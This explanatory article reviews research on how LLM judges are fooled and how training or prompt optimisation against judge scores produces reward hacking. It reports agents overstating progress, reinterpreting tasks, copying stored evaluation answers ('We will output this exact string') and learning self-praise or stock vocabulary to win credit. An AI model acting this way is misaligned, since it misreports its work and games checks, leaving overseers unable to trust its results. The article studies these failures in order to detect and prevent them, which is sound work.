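In one run, the user wanted cruises through the Suez Canal in April and May 2025, with their durations. The agent opened pages on a travel company's website about French Polynesia, Croatia, the Great Lakes and the company's awards, then stopped and reported that it had found no information on Suez cruises. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the run as a failure, with the explanation that the agent had clicked on irrelevant links and could have looked for a page listing all cruises or destinations.

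The rewrite presented the same clicks as a systematic search. The agent had originally dismissed the Croatia page as irrelevant, but in the rewrite it used the page to rule out Mediterranean routes that might connect to the canal. Its visit to the awards page became a check for further listings. The rewrite ended with the agent confirming after an "exhaustive review" that the company didn't offer such cruises, rather than reporting that it had found nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed this version on the grounds that establishing the absence of the information was a valid outcome.

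The judge had switched from grading whether the agent found cruises to grading whether it had established that this company sold none. Sometimes that is the right standard. The agent in the Orbitz run also found no booking option, and its answer counted as a success. But Orbitz showed the hotel as sold out for the requested dates, whereas the cruise agent had only failed to find a listing. The unsupported part of its account was the claim that it had searched thoroughly, which no single screenshot could disprove. A judge therefore has to determine what evidence would establish that something is unavailable and whether the agent collected it, rather than apply one rule to all "not available" answers.

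Judges sometimes substituted an easier goal even when the rewrite had a different purpose. Another user asked for the highest price paid for a high-rise apartment in Mission Bay, San Francisco, in 2021. The agent found a $1.08 billion property sale, recognised that it was an office complex and asked whether to keep looking. The rewrite made the agent sound more confident but kept its admission that this was the wrong kind of property. Claude Sonnet 4 still changed its verdict to a pass, because the agent had found the area's highest-priced property sale and clearly explained the distinction.

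In a third case, the user wanted a hotel in Phuket with a kids' club and a list of its family-friendly features. The agent never identified a hotel and submitted a contact form instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted the form as a reasonable substitute once the agent's reasoning included login trouble and the website's limits as explanations.

*Gaming the Judge* presents these runs as illustrations of recurring errors, so they don't show how common each error is. In each, the written task stays the same, but the judge counts the run as a success for meeting a looser one, which raises the success rate. Someone who read only the judge's explanation of the Suez verdict might well find it convincing, because the explanation would be fair if the user had set the looser task.

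### Warnings, rubrics and extra votes

The researchers' simplest remedy was to warn the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning blindly and to base its verdict on the actions and screenshots. The table shows how much invented progress raised each judge's false positive rate with and without the warning.

| Judge | Rise without warning | Rise with warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixtral-12B | 36 points | 32 points |
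| GPT-4o | 27 points | 18 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| o4-mini | 7.5 points | 3 points |

The researchers also tried a rubric based on WebJudge, in which the judge first lists the task's key requirements. This helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning, and several still had double-digit rises with either remedy. These tests used invented progress, but a list of requirements seems better suited to task reinterpretation. In the Suez run, "list the durations" would have remained an unmet item, though a judge's reasoning could still have led it to mark the item as met.

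Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped a little. Increasing the number of votes from 4 to 32 reduced the relative increase in GPT-4o's false positive rate from nearly 93% to about 84%. Voting reduces random mistakes, but it can't remove an error that the judge makes on most readings.

Making judges harder to fool often lowered their recall, or true positive rate. Strong warnings, or removing the agent's reasoning altogether, cut flip rates by up to 30% to 40% in relative terms but lowered recall by 10 to 20 points. Judges apparently use the reasoning to interpret the actions, since a click on a numbered button means little without an explanation. Removing the reasoning lowered o4-mini's recall by up to 13 points even when nobody had tampered with it.

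In 100 runs with 40 successes and 60 failures, lowering the false positive rate by 9 points, as the warning did for GPT-4o, would prevent about five wrong passes. Losing 10 to 20 points of recall would add four to eight wrong rejections. The researchers conclude that the remedies mostly make judges stricter without making them better at separating real from fake progress. A stricter judge would prevent some inflated scores, but it wouldn't necessarily be better at picking the stronger of two agents.

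### How reliable are the labels?

GPT-5 supplied the success labels for the 500 newly collected runs. One person checked its labels on 50 tasks and agreed with all of them. But only two or four of those 50 runs were successes, judging by two Claude models' scores in the same check, while the main results imply a success rate of about 55% across all 800 runs. With so few successes, the check provides little evidence of how often GPT-5 labels a successful run as a failure. Such mistakes would distort the false positive rates.

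This problem affects the flips less. If a judge changes its verdict when only the reasoning has changed, the wording has influenced it, whichever verdict was right. A bigger limitation is that a model wrote the misleading accounts on the researchers' instructions, and the judges date from 2024 and 2025.

### Newer judges

The closest test with newer models used a false statement from a supposed reviewer instead of the agent. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open-weight models as judges that could run code, query databases and inspect the files an agent had left behind. They recorded each judge's normal verdict, then added a sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite conclusion.

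The sentence overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one database migration, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had been transferred but still failed the run. The judge had reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert in 67% of the verdicts that changed from right to wrong for Sonnet 4.6, and in 75% for Opus 4.7. Tools give a judge better evidence, but the judge already had enough evidence in these cases.

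An agent's own exaggerations would probably have less effect on these judges, because they appear within the record of the run and claim success. The false sentence was about half as effective partway through the record as it was in the judge's instructions. On four of the five datasets, false claims of success also overturned fewer correct verdicts than false claims of failure.

The newer judges may also respond better to warnings. One line telling Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to earlier reviews reduced the share of correct verdicts it reversed from 18% to 5%. But the warning also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the false reviews led it to correct, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of false claim the judge would face, so it may work less well against kinds they did not anticipate.

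### Do agents write this way on their own?

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested whether unedited messages from coding agents change judges' verdicts and found no detectable effect. The experiment covered 21 agent configurations and 100 software issues. The judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol, each graded the agent's code change three ways: alone, with the agent's own final message, and with a message the same agent had written about a different issue.

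On about 820 failed code changes, adding the agent's own message changed the false positive rate by −1.5 percentage points for Gemini, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. The 95% confidence intervals rule out average increases of more than about 3.5 points. This is good evidence that ordinary closing messages don't have a large effect in this setting. It is weaker evidence about web agents, because Li's judges could read the whole code change and didn't see the agent's reasoning at each step. The messages may have given the judges little new information, since submitting a fix already implies that the agent thinks it works.

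Agents make false claims without instructions to mislead, as Advani's customer-service runs showed. But during a task, they seem to understate their progress more often than they exaggerate it. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had tau2-bench agents label the stage they had reached in every message to the customer, then compared the labels with the actual state of the system. For the five agents that were least accurate in the middle of a task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels at that point gave a stage earlier than the actual one. The other 10% to 18% were false claims that the task was complete.

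GPT-6 Astra labelled every mid-task stage correctly once the researchers allowed for a formatting problem. After the task was complete, it was right only 48% of the time, and its wrong labels again named an earlier stage. These errors understate its progress, so they don't look like attempts to impress a judge, though a stage label is much simpler than a written account.

Pressure can produce accounts closer to those in *Gaming the Judge*. In a coding example from *DecepEval* (2026), the agent was told to report progress quickly and warned that it would be penalized immediately if it honestly reported that the code was unmodified. The agent understood the defect but used limited test results to overstate how much it had completed. Because the researchers induced this exaggeration, the example shows what an agent will do under such instructions, but not how often it would exaggerate without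 them.

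## What happens when a model is trained against a judge's score?

In the experiments on rewritten reasoning, researchers produced the misleading accounts on purpose. Training can produce misleading output without anyone intending it, because it makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Researchers call the result reward hacking: the model's score rises, but the model doesn't get better at what the score should measure. (Software that rewrites prompts can cause the same problem without any training.)

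The best evidence comes from models trained to answer medical and science questions in a single response. The figures may not carry over to agents, whose judges score much longer records, but the mechanism should be similar whenever a model is trained against a judge's score.

### From a rubric to a reward

Developers use rubric-based reinforcement learning for tasks where code can't check the answer. One training step goes as follows:

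1. The training software picks a prompt that comes with its own rubric.
2. The model writes several responses to the prompt, often 16.
3. The judge reads each response and returns a yes or no for each criterion.
4. The software turns these verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1.
5. The software adjusts the model so that responses with high rewards become more likely and responses with low rewards less likely.

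If criterion k has weight w_k, and g_k is 1 when the judge credits it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

reward = (w_1 × g_1 + … + w_K × g_K) / (w_1 + … + w_K).

Some rubrics also give negative weights to faults, and the model then earns points by avoiding them.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric for a question about the typical age range for nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children. Under three of its criteria, a response earns credit for giving the usual range as 1 to 4 years (weight 5), giving the peak as 2 to 3 years (weight 3), and linking the risk to loose ligaments (weight 2). I made up the weights for this example. A response that meets only the first and third criteria scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

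A common training method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) compares responses to the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward from each response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four responses that all deserve 0.7, but one adds that the injury is "most common in toddlers", and the judge wrongly accepts this as the peak age. The rewards are 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0. The vague response gets an adjusted score of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so the update makes the vague wording more likely, just as it would if the credit were deserved.

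### Wrong credits grow with training

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the credits a model gains in training are undeserved. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, keeping other settings the same.

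A reference panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same responses with the same rubrics and instructions, but its verdicts never affected training. On responses from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. It wrongly gave credit on 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria, compared with about 5% for GPT-OSS-120B. Developers still use judges like GPT-4o-mini because they are cheap.

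Every 25 training iterations, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge credited then but not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models reject. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel models reject the same four, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because it excludes any credit that even one panel model accepts.

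With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

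The 65% rate covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the model's total score is false. The model did improve at first. The panel's medical reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising. The exploitation rate probably rose partly because these real gains ended. Once a model has learned most of what it can, wrong credits make up a larger share of its new credits.

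A separate medical benchmark, HealthBench, showed the same pattern. With the weak judge, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The paper gives 25%, which doesn't match its own scores. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and was still 0.316 at the end.

GPT-OSS-120B matched labels from medical and science experts about as well as the panel models did. When the panel rejects a credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave, the panel may therefore be wrong, and some of the 15% to 28% may not be exploitation. GPT-4o-mini scored only about four to six points lower against the same labels, on an F1-type measure out of 100, so a modest difference between judges before training became a large one during it. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

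### Three generous readings of the same words

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases in the four runs where the training judge wrongly gave credit, and had a language model describe why the judge had made each mistake. The mistakes fell into three groups. The judge gave full credit when only part of a compound criterion was met (36%), treated something unstated as stated (35%), or accepted a loose match as an exact one (29%).

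The examples in the table are invented. They concern a question about taking paracetamol safely.

| Criterion as written | What the response contains | Criterion as the judge applied it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warns against alcohol and against other products containing paracetamol | "Avoid alcohol while taking it." | Warns against alcohol or other products |
| States that an overdose can damage the liver | "If you have liver disease, ask a doctor first." | Suggests some connection with the liver |
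| Gives the adult maximum as 4 g in 24 hours | "Don't exceed the daily maximum." | Mentions that there is a maximum |

In each row, the judge applies the criterion more generously, although its text hasn't changed. Better wording might not help much, because the grading instructions already required the judge to credit a criterion only if the response met every part of it, except for lists introduced by phrases such as "for example".

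GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, was the same model throughout training, and the mix of its three errors barely changed, but the model being trained produced more responses that triggered them. The strong judge made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. A developer who had measured GPT-4o-mini's accuracy before training would therefore have had an outdated figure by the end, even though the judge and the rubrics stayed the same.

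*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) uses "semantic drift" for a shift in what a criterion means in practice while its text stays the same. The survey gives three causes. The responses may change, so that the judge applies the criterion to unfamiliar cases. The model may learn to satisfy the criterion's wording without serving its purpose. Or the judge may change, as in systems that keep training it.

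They propose measuring drift by having the judge score a fixed set of responses throughout training:

drift at step t = 1 − corr(scores at step t, scores at step 0).

If the judge ranks the responses as it did at the start, the correlation is 1 and the drift is 0. Shan and Shao say the measure still needs empirical validation, and I doubt it would have detected the problem in the Scale AI runs. A frozen judge should give a fixed set of responses roughly the same scores every time, so the measure would have stayed near zero while the exploitation rate in medicine rose by 26 points. The measure can also miss a judge that becomes more lenient toward every response. If the scores of three responses rise from 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the correlation is still 1.

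Shan and Shao also suggest anchoring the scores to a fixed strong judge or to human labels. Anchoring would help more if developers kept adding new responses from the model in training, because the weak judge's errors accumulated in those responses.

### When the rubric is the problem

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves something out. In a simple example from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The response gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name of the capital.

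Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem even with their strong judge. They had the three panel models compare the medical model's responses to 500 prompts before and after training. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they graded without it. When grading without the rubric, they also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

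| Quality | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The responses had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and contained more false claims. The rubrics probably encouraged this, because about 90% of their weight was on criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could be wrong or padded. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the model met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share for "avoid this" criteria fell slightly, from 52% to 50%. The link between the weights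 and the decline is only a correlation, as Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the weights would prevent the decline.

The rubric-free graders weren't neutral either. They were told to count false claims and to score a long, partly wrong list below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but the trained model was likely to fail it. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

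A better judge also reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. In a comparison of all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But even in science, the trained model beat the untrained one on only 37.6% of prompts when the grader had no rubric.

*Rubric Armor* tries to repair rubrics before training starts. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion but does the task badly. If a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. Scoring with the repaired rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one pass. Models trained on the repaired rubrics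 did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. But the method can only fix defects that the attacking model produces, and a model in training generates far more than seven responses.

### A warning signal from the model itself

Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a signal that needs no outside judge, called the self-internalization gap. It measures how closely the model's normal responses resemble those it writes when it can see the rubric.

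At each check, the researchers put the rubric in the model's instructions and had it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated each response's probability under the same model with and without the rubric. The gap is the average log-probability per token without the rubric minus the average with it. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. If training raises the average without the rubric to −0.7 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.1, meaning the model has become more likely to write rubric-guided answers when the rubric is not in its instructions.

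These rubric-guided answers are a useful target because the panel rated them as good even before training. The untrained model scored 0.75 on medical questions when it could see the rubric. Training with the weak judge never raised its score above 0.38 when it answered without seeing the rubric.

The gap tracked the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 in the four runs. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's reward peaked, and sometimes began to widen. The weak judge's own score kept rising until the end or nearly so, so it could not be used to tell when to stop. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across three model sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale. Using the weak judge's score to decide when to stop would have lost between 0.45 and 1.81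 points.

The signal compares the model only with the rubric's criteria, so it can't show that those criteria are wrong. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, although graders without a rubric preferred the untrained model. Developers also need access to the model's token probabilities to compute the signal, and the gap doesn't show which credits are false.

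### Hiding part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues tried to make the reward harder to exploit. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, grade the models' responses to questions outside the training set. They treat Sonnet's score as the better estimate of quality and call it the gold score.

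In the medical run with the largest model (8 billion parameters), both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. In science, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge can't explain this, because it would shift a curve up or down without making one fall as the other rises. They acknowledge that Sonnet's errors could change as the model's style changes.

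By step 600 of the medical run, GPT-4o-mini marked 88% of the criteria as met, while Sonnet marked 49% as met. GPT-4o-mini accepted about 81% of the criteria that Sonnet rejected, which is its false positive rate if Sonnet's verdicts are right.

Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable, and evaluation uses the full rubric. This is meant to make shortcuts less useful, because they aren't rewarded at every step. For example, a model might learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary because many rubrics include "well-organized". With dropout, that habit adds nothing to the reward when the criterion is dropped.

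Habits of form also matter more than memorised answers because they spread further. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a hack tied to a form spreads beyond the training questions, but one tied to a single answer does not.

The table shows the gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late score is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria removed | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
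| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changes the best score the model reaches. It mainly slows the decline afterwards, which is still steep in science. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would give a better model than using dropout and continuing to step 600, so dropout is most useful to developers who can't tell when the peak has passed. Dropping too many criteria also hurts. In medicine, dropping 60% of them gave a slightly lower late score than dropping none.

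The medical gains may be due to chance, because nearly every configuration was run only once. In the main exception, dropping 50% of the criteria appeared to raise the 4-billion-parameter model's late score in medicine from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1. The gains of six to seven points in science are harder to attribute to chance.

A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, so that a near-copy of a removed criterion can't keep rewarding the same habit. It outscored ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain came from the same medical setting, in a comparison that used the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

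Using several judges is another possible remedy, but it doesn't remove errors they share. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* reports that when a group of judges shares a doubt, the model trained on their scores learns to refuse.

### Planting a bias to see when a model finds it

Methods for detecting reward hacking are hard to test with an ordinary judge, because nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adding a known flaw to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on a normal rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, blessings, self-praise and a specific format. They recorded the normal score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the model began to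 exploit the bonus.

Each feature was tested on an instruction-following dataset and a medical one. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. No hacking appeared in the other two runs (blessings in instruction following and the format in medicine), possibly because the model almost never produced those features by chance.

Models exploited a feature sooner if it tended to appear in good responses early in training, presumably because the normal reward was already encouraging it. Self-praise, which was more common in bad responses, took longest to emerge (steps 460 and 478) and did the most damage. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, a model trained without the bonus 47.4, and the model trained with the self-praise bonus 36.1. Of these results, this is the closest to the confident accounts in *Gaming the Judge*, except that here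 the model learned to praise its own work because the bonus rewarded it. Real judges' biases are less regular than a fixed bonus, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces self-praise.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which published hacking patterns a model will exploit when trained against a given judge, so that developers can screen judges in advance.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for the start of hacking in training logs. It is given the prompts, responses, rubrics and overall scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut the model may have learned, counts how often it appears and narrows down when that count rose sharply. Across the six runs with hacking, the best version's estimate of the start was off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation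 missed the hacking in three of the six, even when they were given the scores. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure the rate of false alarms.

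## What happens when software rewrites prompts to raise a judge's score?

Developers can raise a judged score without training a model. Many agents run on models whose weights only the provider can change, so developers work on the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with each task. Software can now rewrite the prompt by trying one version after another and keeping those that score best. Ren and colleagues describe such changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than retraining. Prompt changes can still exploit a judge's mistakes. The most detailed account of how this happens is *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) by Vansh Wahi, an engineer who ran such software in production for several months.

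### The loop

Most of Wahi's agents reviewed contracts, checking for instance whether a clause broke a company's compliance policy. To improve an agent's prompt, the software repeated five steps:

1. Run the agent on a set of test cases.
2. Score the answers, using a judge where code can't compare them with the expected answer.
3. Have a language model diagnose the failures.
4. Have another language model rewrite part of the prompt.
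5. Run the cases again, and keep the new prompt unless the score falls.

A simpler loop rewrote a judge's own prompt. The judge rated code repositories from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness, and the software kept whichever instructions brought the judge's ratings closest to a set of reference ratings.

In a later paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi points out that a scorer that overrates every candidate prompt by the same amount still ranks them correctly. But if it overrates some prompts more than others, picking the highest score favours those prompts.

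### A deleted rubric

In an early version of the judge-improving loop, the rewriting model replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned prose instead of ratings. The parser (the code that extracts the ratings from the judge's answer) found none and filled in a 3 for every quality without reporting an error. The average distance from the reference ratings fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the software selected the broken prompt. Wahi says that only a human audit caught the mistake.

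Rating everything 3 can produce a lower average error than a useful judge does. Suppose the reference ratings of four repositories are 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5 puts them in the right order but is off by 1 point each time. Rating them all 3 is off by 0.5 points on average, but it can't separate the best repository from the worst. Wahi's original judge had a slightly higher average error than a constant 3, and a developer who had made that comparison at the start would have known not to rely on average error alone.

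Parsing errors can also hide improvement. Another rewritten prompt led an agent to return its findings as a list instead of the structure the scoring program required. The classifications were correct, but the program crashed. An error like that can reduce a good prompt's pass rate to 0%. Counting unreadable answers separately would have exposed both problems.

### Borrowed vocabulary

On the compliance tasks, code checked whether the agent reached the right decision on a clause and quoted the right passage, and a judge graded whether its reasoning matched a human reviewer's written explanation. The judge gave heavy weight to certain stock terms. One rewritten prompt had the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms, and the share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

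Some of the extra passes may still have been deserved. Wahi also describes an agent that flagged the right clause for a valid reason but failed because its explanation lacked a standard phrase. If that happened often, the original 23.1% was too low, and the new wording gave the agent credit it already deserved. The agent was no better either way, but people would have to read the explanations to determine which score was more accurate.

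The percentages are also hard to reconcile with each other. Each compliance suite (a fixed set of test cases) had between 9 and 19 cases. In that range, only 3 passes out of 13 gives 23.1%, while 80.0% requires the number of cases to be a multiple of five. The two figures therefore cover different numbers of cases, unless Wahi pooled several suites.

### A wrong label

Prompt rewriting can do damage even when the judge applies its instructions correctly. Wahi's labels came from a program that converted human contract reviewers' decisions into test cases. If a record lacked a certain piece of text, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment explained why it wasn't.

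One agreement with such a label lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted this as a false alarm. The rewriting model then removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which made the agent agree better with the labels but worse at reviewing contracts.

Wrong labels don't always have this effect. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave rewriting software wrong answers to learn from and found no significant loss of accuracy on science, logic or arithmetic questions. They think rewriting usually helps with general matters, such as answer format or step-by-step reasoning, and rarely draws on any particular question.

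Wahi's loop probably fared worse for two reasons. His faulty labels all erred in the same direction, whereas the wrong answers that Melcer and colleagues used didn't fit any sensible rule. Melcer's starting prompts were also very short, such as an instruction to answer a multiple-choice question, so they contained no correct rules that could be deleted.

### Stored answers

In Wahi's early runs, agents could read files, and their working folders still held results from previous evaluations. Agents opened those files and copied the expected answer. One wrote in its reasoning, "We will output this exact string." These runs scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases. After Wahi deleted the stored results and removed the file tools, the score fell to 68.1%, or 32 cases. On five smaller suites, runs with access to the answers also scored 100%, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% without access.

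The agents did this without help from the rewriting software, but a loop that selects prompts by score would keep one that encouraged it. Wahi's safeguards later blocked three rewritten prompts that told the agent to read files or run commands.

The 32-point gap may overstate the effect of copying, because some agents needed their file tools for other reasons. In one clean baseline, four cases timed out because the prompt required the agent to read a reference file first. All four passed with a new instruction to skip the file. If those cases belonged to the 47-case suite, they would account for 8.5 points of the gap.

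A mistake in the test suite exposed the copying. One case required the agent to flag the full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, though no sensible reading of the contract supports that. An agent that had not copied the answers could pass at most 46 of the 47 cases, so a perfect score meant that the answers had leaked. Wahi now recommends including one such case, as a canary, in every suite.

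*ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses sets of impossible coding tasks to measure cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54.0% of one set, so a single canary can miss even a model that cheats often. If a model cheats on each case independently at that rate, three canaries would catch it about 90% of the time (1 − 0.46³).

### Six attempts to repair the judge

The judge that rated code was too generous. It gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. Wahi tried to correct the judge over six rounds. The counts in the table are calculated from his percentages.

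| Round | Judge's prompt | Exact matches (of 54) | Share | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in backend code | 25 | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for event subscriptions left open | 23 | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 28 | 51.9% | 0.57 |

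Until round 6, the judge gave its score first and then explained it. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that follows the score can't influence it. Wahi emphasises the 9.3-point rise in exact agreement from round 5 to round 6, which is the right comparison for the effect of the order because the rubric's wording stayed the same. But over the whole repair effort, exact agreement rose by only 5.6 points, or three repositories.

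Even the larger gain could be chance, because Wahi ran each round once. At best, five repositories changed from a mismatch to a match and none changed the other way. If the order made no difference, five changes would all go in the same direction one time in 16. The average error also fell to its lowest value, which is some further evidence that the gain was real.

A bigger problem is that senior engineers provided the reference ratings for only 15 of the 54 repositories. Wahi tuned a language model to within 0.3 points of the engineers' ratings on average, then used it to rate the other 39. Most of the table therefore measures agreement between two models.

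This also complicates Wahi's claim that the judge's prompt overfitted, meaning that it worked better on the cases used for tuning than on new ones. The prompt matched the human ratings on 80% of a 15-repository tuning set but only 51.9% of all 54 repositories. (Elsewhere he gives the size of the tuning set as 10.) If the tuning set was the 15 repositories that people had rated, the judge matched 12 of those and 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Either overfitting or a difference between the model's ratings and the engineers' would produce that drop.

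Independent evidence supports letting a judge reason before it gives a verdict, at least on easier comparisons. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), judges that had to give a verdict without an explanation were generally less consistent on an easier set of comparisons. On a harder set, weaker models often did much worse without explaining, but a few of the strongest did as well or slightly better.

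Wahi's conclusion that rewording a rubric doesn't work is less certain. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), successive revisions of a judge's prompt raised its kappa with human reviewers from 0.37 to 0.55. The result in *When Gradients Collide* (2026) is closer to Wahi's. Automatically optimising judges' prompts for several criteria at once failed to beat the initial prompt in 6 of 10 configurations.

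### Safeguards around the loop

Wahi recommends keeping the judge but not letting it make the final decision. His later system divides the work among four language-model components. The Critic diagnoses failures but may not write prompt text. The Optimizer writes changes but can't test or apply them. The Teacher reviews each change but can't edit it. Only the Orchestrator can read files, run evaluations and apply changes.

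Before the Teacher sees a change, code checks it. The change may add at most one example and make at most two edits, or five if the Critic has called for a larger restructuring. It may not tell the agent to read files or run commands, and the prompt must keep its required output format. The Teacher can't overrule a rejection. In one run, the Critic, Optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while running the test cases used about 45 million.

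When the Teacher rejects its work, the Optimizer receives the objections and can try again, up to three times. Wahi acknowledges that this may teach the Optimizer to satisfy the Teacher without fixing the problem.

The system also sets some cases aside at the start and never shows them to the Critic, Optimizer or Teacher. If the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the held-out ones, the new prompt is probably fitted to details of the training cases. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this good evidence that the improvement was general, but the 10.5 points come from two cases, and he says that rerunning a suite can change the result by one case.

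Held-out cases also offer little protection against flawed scoring. The same judge scores them, so a preamble that earns undeserved credit on the training cases should earn it on the held-out cases too, although Wahi suggests that held-out cases can reveal gross vocabulary matching. The faulty labelling program could also affect both groups. Canary cases wouldn't reveal either problem, because neither involves the agent seeing the answers.

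Across ten suites and about fifty rounds of rewriting, the system logged 13 rejections or reversions.

| Reason | Events |
| --- | --- |
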